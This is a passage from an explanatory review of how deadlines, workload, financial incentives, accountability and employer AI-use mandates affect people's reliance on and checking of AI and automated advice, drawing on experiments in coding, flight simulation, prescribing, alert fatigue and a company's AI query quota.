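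The researchers present this as a success for the score because it detected an effect that the other measures missed. But a much simpler measure also detected it. The share of steps in which developers used AI at all was apparently 16.4% in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). Calculating this share still requires a language model to label the steps, but not to generate new ones.

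Using this result as evidence about deadlines is also somewhat circular. Padmakumar and colleagues treated it as established that time pressure increases reliance, and used that to check whether the score works. Their sources include the pathology and alien experiments, where the effect was partial. A reader who is unsure about both the score and the effect of deadlines can take the result as mild support for each.

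Developers with more time may also score lower just because they do more. If a developer finishes the same AI-assisted application and then spends two hours polishing it by hand, n and m both rise and her score falls, although she offloaded exactly as much as before. The four-hour group did take slightly more steps, averaging 176 against 150 for the one-hour group. But a rough calculation from the averages suggests that the extra steps explain only part of the gap. The one-hour group's score implies that the tool saved them about 123 steps. If it had saved the four-hour group as many, their score would have been about 0.41, well above the measured 0.308. So the developers with four hours probably did hand over less of the work.

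The way developers used the tool also suggests that the shorter deadline increased reliance. Developers in the one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of the interactions that the researchers labelled, compared with 11.9% in the four-hour group. They rejected the output in 15.6% of interactions, compared with 22.8% in the four-hour group. They also asked the AI to do a task more often and asked it for help with planning less often.

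None of this shows overreliance, because nobody counted how many errors the developers accepted. The closest evidence is a ten-question quiz on how their own programs worked. Across all participants, developers with higher offloading scores did slightly worse on the quiz (correlation −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when Padmakumar and colleagues excluded 11 developers who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs. They chose whom to exclude after seeing the data, so the stronger figure deserves little weight. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and they may have been learning from it.

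In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which a total of 1,372 participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could choose to ask a chatbot during the test, and the researchers used hidden instructions to make it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

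People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, which had no special time limit or bonus, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects did not depend on the chatbot's overall accuracy, using it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. Consulting it was therefore reasonable, although people accepted wrong answers on questions they would otherwise have got right.

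Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing over a well-defined task, such as using a calculator for a sum. However, the drop in accuracy cannot show how much scrutiny people applied, because they may have skipped checking the answer or checked it and missed the error.

In the second experiment, the researchers added time pressure, which they expected to increase reliance because people would have less time to deliberate. When the chatbot was right, it made up for some of the accuracy people lost under time pressure. When it was wrong, it lowered accuracy whether or not people were under time pressure. These results show that surrender to the chatbot persisted under time pressure, but not that it increased.

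The third experiment paid people for each right answer and told them after every question whether they were right. Scores went up, especially when the chatbot was right, and Shaw and Nave think that surrender may have weakened somewhat. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. Because the money and the feedback came together, it is unclear which helped. Under the checking rule, a bonus increases what people lose by being wrong, while feedback lets them learn how often the chatbot is wrong. An employer who wanted to copy the result would have to provide both, but most jobs do not reveal the right answer within seconds.

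The results give some support to both explanations for unchecked acceptance. People accepted answers unchecked even without a deadline, and those who trusted AI more did so more often, as expected if trust is the cause. People who enjoy effortful thinking less and those who scored lower on a reasoning test also did so more often. For them, checking is more tiring or less likely to succeed, so it may not seem worth the effort even when they have time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer, which gave them less reason to check again.

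### Severity, tool quality and measurement

Whether people need the tool to meet a deadline depends partly on how tight the deadline is. Rieger and colleagues' hurried participants made up for some of the lost time by searching faster. They uncovered 14.7% of the image per second, compared with 11.3% in the ten-second group, and on bags with a weapon they looked at about as much of the image as that group did. They found fewer weapons, but searching faster helped them cope without the aid. With a much tighter limit, searching faster would not be enough, and they might have only the aid's output to go on. A developer with one hour to build a web application may be in a similar position, because typing faster can hardly make up for three missing hours.

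People also have more reason to rely on a tool if it outperforms them when they are hurried. In the alien puzzles, the AI's recommendations were worth 0.70 points on average. Participants without AI scored 0.66 when they saw no clocks and 0.51 when they did, so the AI's advantage grew from 0.04 to 0.19 points. The luggage aid was right 85% of the time, while participants who had five seconds were right on 83.7% of images, so even they had little to gain in overall accuracy. Reliance rose in the puzzle experiment, where following the tool had become much more worthwhile, but not in the luggage experiment. This is what we would expect if people respond to a deadline fairly sensibly, though two experiments with different tasks can't settle the matter.

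Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 60% tumour cells, the AI says 20%, and she settles on 45% when unhurried or 35% under the countdown. The countdown raises her weight on the advice from 0.375 to 0.625. The count of harmful switches would not change, because both answers are above the 25% threshold. Rosbach and colleagues could therefore find more reliance by one measure and no change by the other in the same 560 estimates.

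Rieger and colleagues inferred dependence on the aid from accuracy, speed and how much of the image people searched, rather than counting how often people followed it. The aid was about as accurate as the hurried participants, so people could have followed it much more often with little change in their overall accuracy. But because the aid raised many false alarms, following it more closely should have made people report weapons more readily. They did report weapons more readily with the aid than without it, but the shorter time limit did not clearly change the size of that difference.

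## What workload does to reliance

A deadline limits the time for one case, but a worker can also run short of time because she has too many cases. Suppose the claims reviewer works 480 minutes a day. Processing a claim with the software's recommendation takes her two minutes, and checking the recommendation takes six more. As before, the software is wrong on 5% of claims, and a check catches 60% of its errors. The table shows how many claims she can check if she has to process every claim.

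| Claims per day | Minutes left for checking | Claims she can check | Wrong recommendations | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 360 | 60 (all) | 3 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 240 | 40 (one in three) | 6 | 4.8 |
| 240 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With four times as many claims to handle, she lets ten times as many errors through, although she trusts the software no more than before. People use "workload" to mean a long queue like hers, but also having several tasks at once or the tiredness that follows hours of work. Each can affect reliance differently.

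### Several tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which participants had to notice themselves.

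When monitoring an automated system was their only task, participants caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, some participants had a system that was equally reliable throughout, while others had one that switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant-reliability system were catching substantially fewer failures than those whose system varied.

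The checking rule easily explains the first result. Someone with nothing else to do loses nothing by looking at the gauges, but someone who is steering has to look away from the flight path each time she checks them. The rule explains the second result less well, because both groups had the same tasks. Having several tasks seems to have given people a reason to look away from the gauges, and a system whose reliability never changed seems to have made them comfortable doing so. Some of the steady systems had low reliability, so complacency apparently did not require a nearly perfect tool.

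*Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a set of unofficial notes on Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper, adds rough figures from these flight simulations. People detected over 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored by hand, but far fewer when the monitoring was automatic and they had other tasks. If they had the same other tasks in both cases, workload alone did not cause the misses, because they could cope with all three tasks and monitored less carefully once a machine was monitoring too.

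*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, uses attention to explain both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately. It describes manual tasks as competing with the automated one for attention. On this view, a person can overrely on a tool without a deadline or unusual trust in it, simply because another task on the screen needs more of her attention.

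### Many cases in a queue

A reviewer with 240 claims handles them one at a time, so she doesn't have to divide her attention, but every minute she spends on one claim delays the rest. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied this kind of workload in a laboratory experiment in which people recommended jokes to simulated customers. The experiment had roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's news article about the study, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

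Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, then chose which of eight other jokes the customer would like most. Some participants had no algorithm. The others had either a superior or an inferior algorithm and could click a button that displayed its choice and selected it for them. Customers arrived quickly in the high-load condition and more slowly in the low-load condition.

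Snyder and colleagues told the high-load group that a new customer would arrive every eight seconds on average, for five rounds of five minutes. The screen showed the waiting customers as a line of yellow circles. Participants earned money for high ratings and short waits, and nothing for customers still in line at the end of a round.

Eight seconds is hardly enough to read four ratings and compare eight jokes. Each extra second also delays everyone in line. If six customers are waiting, a participant who thinks for five more seconds adds five seconds to the waits of seven people, or 35 seconds in total.

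In the working paper *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), participants used an algorithm's advice more when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. Snyder, Keppler and Leider report that the effect of faster arrivals grew over time, because participants who served more customers got more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. After each customer, the screen showed how much the recommendation had earned. Some of the extra reliance may therefore have come from faster learning, not only from hurry. A claims reviewer with a long queue would not learn faster if she never found out which of her decisions were wrong.

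Using the advice did not by itself make people faster. Participants with an algorithm served customers more quickly than those without one only when the load was high and the algorithm was the superior one, although working faster would have earned them more in every condition. Snyder and colleagues explain this by separating the decision to use advice from the time people spend deliberating about it. Someone who needs 15 seconds to choose a joke alone may click the button, look at the algorithm's choice and spend the same 15 seconds deciding whether she agrees, so using the advice saves her no time.

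A worker has to stop deliberating to save time. She has good reason to keep deliberating if the algorithm is inferior, and little reason to hurry if the line is short. Participants with a long line and the superior algorithm spent less time on each customer when they used the advice than participants in other conditions did. They became especially quick in the later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to the advice. Snyder says in the university's article that workers take an algorithm's advice quickly only if they trust it, and that even then workload and time pressure "have to be right". People here seem to have needed both trust and a lack of time to accept advice unchecked, though the two are often presented as rival explanations.

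This was not necessarily overreliance. Participants with the superior algorithm made better recommendations than those with none, so customers probably benefited when participants followed it more. Participants with the inferior algorithm did slightly worse than those with none. But a joke recommendation has no correct answer, unlike a claim decision, so we can't tell from the experiment how many errors a more careful participant would have caught. The stakes were also low. In the example from the instructions, a customer who waits 23.5 seconds and rates the joke 6.5 is worth 16 cents.

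### Tiredness after long work

Participants in the joke experiment might also have deferred to the algorithm in later rounds because they were tired. Checking takes a tired person more effort and is probably less likely to reveal an error, so the checking rule predicts that she will check less. But the five rounds lasted only 25 minutes in total, and learning explains the change at least as well.

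In the flight simulations, people with the steady system caught fewer failures after about 20 minutes. People with the changing system caught substantially more, though they had been working just as long on the same tasks. Tiredness may have lowered detection in both groups, but it can't explain the difference between them.

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, often within the first hour. This is a serious problem for anyone who monitors an automated system all day. The effect of eight hours of work on someone who decides cases is less clear. By then she may accept every recommendation or, too tired to read them, fall back on her own rules of thumb.

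A good test of whether fatigue increases reliance, separately from time pressure, would give a reviewer the same number of claims and the same amount of time early and late in a shift, with the same number of wrong recommendations planted in each batch. Comparing her ordinary mornings and afternoons wouldn't separate the two causes, because by late afternoon she also has less time left to finish the day's claims.

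### Complex cases and interruptions

Doctors' workload increases when patients are more complicated and when colleagues interrupt the doctors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients in a simulated hospital system. One medicine on each patient's list was clearly unsafe for that patient.

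The students knew they would get no alerts for three of the patients. For three others, an alert correctly warned them about the unsafe medicine. For the remaining three, the system missed the unsafe medicine and falsely warned them about a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with a built-in drug reference.

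Simple cases had three medicines to prescribe and six pieces of information to consider, while complex cases had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information. In some simple cases, a dose calculation interrupted the students and required them to remember three pieces of information. The table shows how often they made each mistake without alerts and with wrong alerts.

| Case | Missed the unsafe medicine: no alerts | Missed the unsafe medicine: wrong alerts | Withheld the safe medicine: no alerts | Withheld the safe medicine: wrong alerts |
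|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts caused many mistakes in simple, complex and interrupted cases. Students given wrong alerts did no worse on complex or interrupted cases than on simple ones, and the small differences could easily be chance. At first sight, these results suggest that workload had no effect on automation bias.

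Lyell and colleagues are cautious about this result. Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines in simple and complex cases alike, so the complex cases may not have been much harder. If they weren't, the experiment hardly tested the effect of difficulty. The interruptions were also mild. When students returned to their work, the half-finished order was still on the screen and they had plenty of time to remember what came next.

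The timing of the interruption also limits the result. It came only while a student was viewing drug information, and the analysis left out students who never triggered it, so the interrupted group contains only people who looked something up. With wrong alerts, 116 of the 120 students triggered the interruption, compared with 84 without alerts. Wrong alerts apparently led more students to open the reference, but 79% of those 116 still missed the unsafe medicine. Many of them had time to check but were presumably reading about the safe medicine that the system had flagged.

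The students also didn't have to do several tasks at once. Lyell and colleagues note that other researchers have found automation bias in some single tasks, despite what they describe as the prevailing view that it arises only when people do several things at once. They suggest that it depends on how complex the automation's output is to verify. This could explain why people who had only gauges to watch caught nearly every failure while the students missed most of the unsafe medicines. Someone who looks at an abnormal gauge can spot the problem fairly easily, but has to compare a drug with the patient's history to recognize a dangerous prescription.

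### When more alerts mean less reliance

Parasuraman and Riley wrote that workload can influence whether people use automation, but they did not think it was a good predictor. Its influence interacts with trust and risk, and people differ greatly. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* notes that operators often gave high workload as a reason for using automation, yet making a task harder in the laboratory often did not change how much people used it. One possible reason is the effort of deciding whether and how to use an aid, which the paper calls cognitive overhead. A busy pilot may keep flying by hand because setting up the autopilot would take more attention than she can spare.

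In clinics, overload can lead people to stop relying on a tool altogether. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and around 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, and clinicians overall accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts.

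Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given reminder. This is close to what we would expect if clinicians had time for a fixed number of reminders per visit. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19.4% of them, or about 0.62 per visit. With 4.2 reminders and a 30% lower acceptance rate, she would accept about 0.57, so the extra reminder would mostly add to the number she dismisses.

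Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. More than a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats. They may have had good reason, for instance if the patient had already refused a vaccine.

Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year, and concluded there was no evidence that workload itself had an effect. But annual totals are a poor measure of how busy a clinician is at any moment. A part-time doctor who sees a patient every ten minutes can have fewer visits in a year than a full-time doctor who sees one every half hour. The researchers had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking. The study was also observational,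 so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders, the one for flu vaccination. The researchers think it fell because, by late in the season, more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Their data count against the popular idea that clinicians gradually stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often.

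Whether this is underreliance depends on how many of the ignored alerts were right. Parasuraman and Riley blame the neglect of automation largely on false alarms, which designers produce when they forget how rare the danger is. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alert system flags every dangerous one but also 5% of safe ones. It would flag about 51 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and 50 of those would be safe. A clinician who ignored all 51 alerts would be right about 50 of them but would miss the dangerous prescription.

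Studies of alert fatigue rarely separate appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one reported explicit criteria for when alert fatigue is present, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. They recommend looking instead for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

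Their caution seems justified, because an override rate can change without anyone behaving differently. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists had accepted 70 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode. If they treated the remaining 500 as before, they would accept 70 of them, or 14%, and the override rate would fall to 86%. They would still have 500 fewer useless alerts to dismiss.

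### Following or ignoring, whichever is quicker

Overloaded people relied more on the joke algorithm and less on the clinical reminders. The difference makes sense if they took whichever option was quicker, as people often seem to do under a deadline. In the joke experiment, people could select the algorithm's choice with one click, but had to compare eight jokes if they ignored it. A clinician who accepts a reminder has to order a test or discuss a vaccine, but she can dismiss it and go on with the visit. In the flight simulations, relying on the automated monitoring was quickest because it required no action.

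People sometimes follow false drug alerts and sometimes override nearly every alert they see. The medical students withheld a safe medicine because of a false alarm in about 64% of cases, while the New York clinicians accepted less than 1% of all their drug alerts. When an alert appeared, the students could either remove the medicine or give a reason for prescribing it anyway. Removing it was easy, and no real patient went untreated, whereas a clinician who drops a medicine may have to find another treatment and explain the change to the patient. The groups also differed in experience and in how many alerts they had already seen, so the difficulty of complying is probably only part of the explanation.

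Speed can't fully explain the results of the joke experiment either, because most groups kept deliberating about the advice when accepting it at once would have earned them more. People also have to think the algorithm is good enough to rely on, which is why its quality mattered as well as the workload.

People who supervise several AI agents have a queue of requests and several tasks at once. Suppose a developer runs five coding agents, and each asks her to approve an action every three minutes. She receives 100 requests an hour. If reading a request properly takes a minute, she can read at most 60 of them, even if she does nothing else. Approving is usually the quick option, because an agent whose request she rejects needs new instructions, and one left waiting does no work.

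The experiments on gauges, jokes and prescriptions suggest that a reviewer will approve some requests without reading them, but we can't tell from them how many. Researchers could find out by recording how long she has each request open, since she can't have read a 200-line change that she approves after two seconds.

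## Rewards for accuracy, speed and AI use

Employers influence whether staff check automated output through rewards as well as through deadlines and caseloads. An insurer can reward a claims reviewer for being accurate, for being fast or for using the software. Rewarding accuracy gives her more reason to check the software's output, while rewarding speed gives her less. Rewarding use of the software does neither, because she earns the reward whether or not she checks.

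In the earlier example, a check took six minutes of her time, worth $1.80 on an ordinary day, and saved her $3.00 on average. Suppose the insurer now pays her $1 for each claim she closes. Closing a claim without checking takes two minutes, so each check also costs her the bonus on three claims, which brings its total cost to $4.80. This is more than the check saves her, so she stops checking, as she did under the deadline.

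The insurer would have to raise what an error costs her from $100 to more than $160 to make checking worthwhile again, for example by deducting more than $60 from her pay. But it can only deduct for errors it finds, so if its auditors find one in ten, the deduction has to be more than $600. Rewarding speed costs the insurer much less, because a computer can count closed claims, while a person has to reread the file to check whether the decision was right.

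### Paying people to be right

The 50-cent bonus in the maze experiments reduced overreliance. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, also tested financial incentives without the feedback that Shaw and Nave had added, and found a much weaker result.

The researchers asked crowd workers in the United States to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was a real text classifier that was right about 86% of reviews in testing, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right.

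In the first experiment, 40 people expected a fixed payment and 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for mistakes. For half of their 16 reviews, each wrong answer would take 80 cents off a possible $2, and for the other half, 10 cents off a possible $1.

People with 80 cents at stake switched from a wrong answer to right advice more often than people on fixed pay (p = 0.008), but they were no better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong (p = 0.995). People with 10 cents at stake resisted wrong advice less often than people on fixed pay (p = 0.013). Both significant differences were tiny, at about 0.02 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap between the groups).

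The larger deduction slightly reduced underreliance but did not change overreliance. Haduong and Smith say that it reduced overreliance, but the evidence they cite, a rise in switches to right advice, shows a fall in underreliance. They also say that people discounted wrong advice more often when the stakes were higher. That is true only when the 80-cent reviews are compared with the 10-cent reviews. Compared with fixed pay, the deductions did not protect people against wrong advice.

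The task may explain why. Participants were right 48% of the time on fixed pay and 49% with deductions, about as often as if they had guessed. In the checking rule, d is then close to zero, and no reward for accuracy can make a check worthwhile if the check reveals nothing. People in the maze study could find the right exit if they tried hard enough, so paying them to try had some effect. In this study, people considered the advice for an average of 69 seconds when 80 cents was at stake and 63 seconds when 10 cents was, but the times varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

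The second experiment, with 76 people, added explanations by highlighting words that had pushed the classifier towards "genuine" or "fake". People facing deductions were no longer clearly better than people on fixed pay at taking right advice (p = 0.553), and with ten cents at stake they were again worse at resisting wrong advice (p = 0.009). Haduong and Smith suspect that the explanations were too persuasive. One of the highlighted words was "is", which the classifier associated with genuine reviews. Highlighting that word doesn't help people check whether a review is genuine, whereas the highlighted path in the maze study let them see where the AI had gone through a wall.

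The first version of the paper was subtitled "Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making", but a later version reports mixed effects. It compares a bonus for correct answers, a deduction for wrong ones, and a bonus for correct answers within a time limit. Pay depended on accuracy in all three groups, so the comparison cannot show whether paying for accuracy is better than not paying for it.

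The later version's regressions are less favourable to pressure than the original title. If higher values of the pressure variable mean more pressure, as its name suggests, each step up lowered the rate at which people resisted wrong advice by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.001) and lowered overall accuracy by 0.016 (p = 0.007). The regressions give only one figure for pressure, so they don't show whether the deduction or the time limit was responsible.

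Explanations lowered resistance to wrong advice by 0.069 (p = 0.007). The researchers got some of these explanations by asking ChatGPT to say in under 50 words why a review was genuine, or why it was deceptive. A language model can probably argue for a wrong conclusion it has been given about as fluently as for a right one.

Haduong and Smith also rejected about 75% of submissions because people had failed attention checks, got distracted or used AI to answer the open questions. The remaining participants were probably more conscientious than most, and a bonus may have a larger effect on people who would otherwise make little effort.

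### Holding people accountable

An employer can also hold people accountable for their decisions without paying them extra. The early experiments on accountability used flight simulators. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows how common automation errors are in such a task when participants have little at stake. Eighty students took part for course credit. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

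On six occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed it 3.9 times out of six on average, and only one student never did. They also missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.2 of the same events. The students thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust does not explain these errors well. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

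In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested in two groups of people whether accountability reduces automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known account in 2000. According to the summary in RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), automation bias fell when people were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability made people answer for being right. The checking rule predicts no such benefit from accountability for speed, which would give people a reason to check less.

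Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias*, pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and telling them that they were accountable made no significant difference. Perhaps this was because pilots, unlike students in a laboratory, are already used to answering for their flights. When the researchers analysed the results afterwards, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation made fewer errors. But these pilots may also be careful people who would check the automation anyway, so the finding does not show that employers can reduce errors by making pilots feel accountable.

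*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but only when they were not held accountable, presumably because accountable students identified more targets themselves. The result needs replication because each condition had so few students.

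These experimenters knew the right answer to every case. In an office, a manager who asks a reviewer for reasons may not know whether the decision was right, and the reviewer may then spend her time writing a defensible note instead of looking for errors.

### Making AI use part of the job

Since 2025, many employers have tied rewards to AI use itself. In mid-2025 Julia Liuson, who heads the Microsoft division responsible for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, told staff in a memo that "using AI is no longer optional". She urged managers to consider AI use when evaluating staff, according to ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad*. The consulting firm Accenture told senior staff in early 2026 that it would consider "regular adoption" of AI in promotions, the Financial Times reported. The firm began tracking their weekly log-ins (Jordamøn, 2026, *Adopt or Else*).

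Other companies have looser rules. In 2026, Google started to count AI use in some software engineers' performance reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It*. Amazon's cloud division leaves AI use out of reviews, but a person familiar with the matter said managers consider it for promotions. The Information reported that Meta would evaluate developers on their AI use. A Meta spokesperson later told IT Brew that the company rates the "impact generated by these tools" rather than usage (*Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*, 2026).

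Some employers set quotas for AI use. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in performance reviews, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that requires its programmers to generate more than 80% of their code with AI, which affects their quarterly ratings. The head of Xiaomi's language-model team said that members who had fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some employers require staff to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the report at length.

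These measures reward different behaviour. An employee can log in every week without asking a question, or use up tokens by requesting a long report that nobody reads. Both waste time but have little effect on the quality of her work. A quota for AI-written code comes closer to rewarding acceptance of the tool's output, because a programmer who rewrites a faulty function by hand lowers her score. A rating for impact leaves her free to check or ignore the tool, if her manager can tell what her impact was.

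### Why employers require it

Employers who want a return on expensive licences need people to use the tools. Joshua Brown, head of information security at Spektrum Labs, told IT Brew that companies want to know they are getting their money's worth and that fear of missing out also motivates them. Roy Akerman of the security firm Silverfort likes mandates because they encourage staff to use approved tools. Huxiu reports that technology companies want to show that their own staff widely use their AI before they sell it to others, and that some employers use the results to decide whom to move or dismiss.

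A better reason to require AI use is that workers may not try a useful tool because they like their routines, don't want to spend time learning it or fear that it will replace them. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company whose AI assistant could help a salesperson prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by hand. The company opened it to about 5,000 employees in March 2025, and by the end of the month only 14.8% had tried it. If the tool saves that much time, requiring employees to try it could benefit them as well as the company.

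It is hard to learn from surveys how much AI use is mere compliance. AI Resume Builder, which presumably has a commercial interest in AI at work, found in September 2025 that 58% of 1,295 companies required at least some employees to use it. Section, an AI consulting firm, found that 42% of workers in the technology industry said their manager expected daily use, up from 32% eight months earlier. Both figures describe what employers demand, and neither measures whether anyone checked the output. A worker whose manager expects her to use AI might use it anyway because it helps her, and she might not be able to separate the two reasons even if a survey asked. Changing the requirement and seeing which uses disappear would be a better way to measure compliance.

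### What happened when a company lowered its target

The medical-device company made such a change at the end of March 2025, when it began requiring employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them 200 yuan if they kept falling short. The requirement persuaded many employees to try the assistant, though only 59.1% had used it at least once by the end of June.

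The fine came to about 2% of average monthly pay. For someone who works 170 hours a month, that is about three and a half hours' pay, or about one minute's pay for each of the 200 queries. An employee with no real use for the assistant would lose more by spending five minutes on every query than by paying the fine, but pasting in the same question again takes only a few seconds.

Many employees seem to have sent unnecessary queries to meet the monthly target of 200. Gong and colleagues had the text and time of every query and sorted the queries with a language model, which agreed well with human judges on a sample of 1,000. Under the target, 31% of queries were exact repeats of the employee's own earlier queries that month or were unrelated to work. The true share may be higher, because a repeated question with one word changed would not count as a repeat. Among employees who used the assistant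 at all in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Each of the last workdays of the month accounted for 7–8% of its queries, compared with about 3% for each workday in the first half.

In July, after employees had complained that the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100. Some branches read the memo announcing the change as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, others later, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year. This let Gong and colleagues compare employees under the two targets in the same month, and they found no sign that trends had differed between the branches before the change.

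With the lower target, employees sent about 29 (30%) fewer queries a month. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29, so most of the use that the higher target had added was filler. Other queries fell by 2.7, which could be chance, though the margin of error runs from about 12 fewer to six more. Employees also sent about 11 more queries a month that received the highest score for relevance to their work.

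Monthly sales rose by 7% among the about 500 salespeople whose results were available. The researchers cannot tell whether the salespeople spent less time on filler, asked better questions or had the end of the month free for customers. The salespeople worked in only eight branches, so the size of the gain is less certain than the fall in queries. Nothing in the study suggests that the assistant harmed sales, and the salespeople may have relied on it for real work as much as before.

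### When required use becomes overreliance

Employees who repeatedly paste in questions to meet a quota and never read the answers raise use without raising overreliance, because an unread answer cannot mislead them. A mandate to use AI can cause overreliance only if people act on the extra output, and whether it does depends on how much they check that output.

Suppose the claims reviewer sends 100 letters a month and chooses to let AI draft 30 of them. One draft in 20 cites the wrong policy clause, and a check catches 60% of these errors. The insurer then requires her to use AI for 90 letters.

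| Situation | AI drafts | Drafts with an error | Errors sent | Share of faulty drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary use, every draft checked | 30 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Mandate, every draft checked | 90 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Mandate, no drafts checked | 90 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 100% |

If she checks as carefully as before, the mandate triples the number of AI errors she sends because she uses three times as many drafts. Her own letters would have contained mistakes too, so the policyholders may be no worse off. The share of faulty drafts she accepts rises only if she checks less carefully.

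She may well check less. At six minutes a draft, checking 90 drafts instead of 30 takes nine hours a month instead of three, and she gets credit under the mandate for the drafts but not for the time spent checking them. She has a reason to keep checking if the insurer also samples her letters and rewards accuracy, or counts checking as part of her workload. The mandate may also make the drafts worse. She probably chose AI for the 30 letters it wrote best, and the other 60 may include the complicated cases where it makes more mistakes.

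Brown suggests that managers tell employees what they want to achieve with AI instead of just telling them to use more of it. Conductor, a marketing firm with 300 employees, partly does this. According to Hindustan Times, it gives each employee an AI competency score from one to five and reserves the five for people who build systems that improve their colleagues' work. But a system that makes colleagues faster may look like an improvement even if it doesn't make them more accurate, so the firm would still need to check for errors.

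Disengagement could reduce checking as well. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford whom the Washington Post interviewed, co-authored a report that found mandates to use AI may raise productivity at first, but employees later tend to feel devalued and find ways to comply mindlessly. Employees who feel devalued have little reason to look for mistakes in a draft. Huxiu described a Chinese employee who deliberately left the AI's errors uncorrected because he feared it would learn his work and he would lose his job. He had noticed the errors, so more time or less trust in the tool would not have made him correct them.

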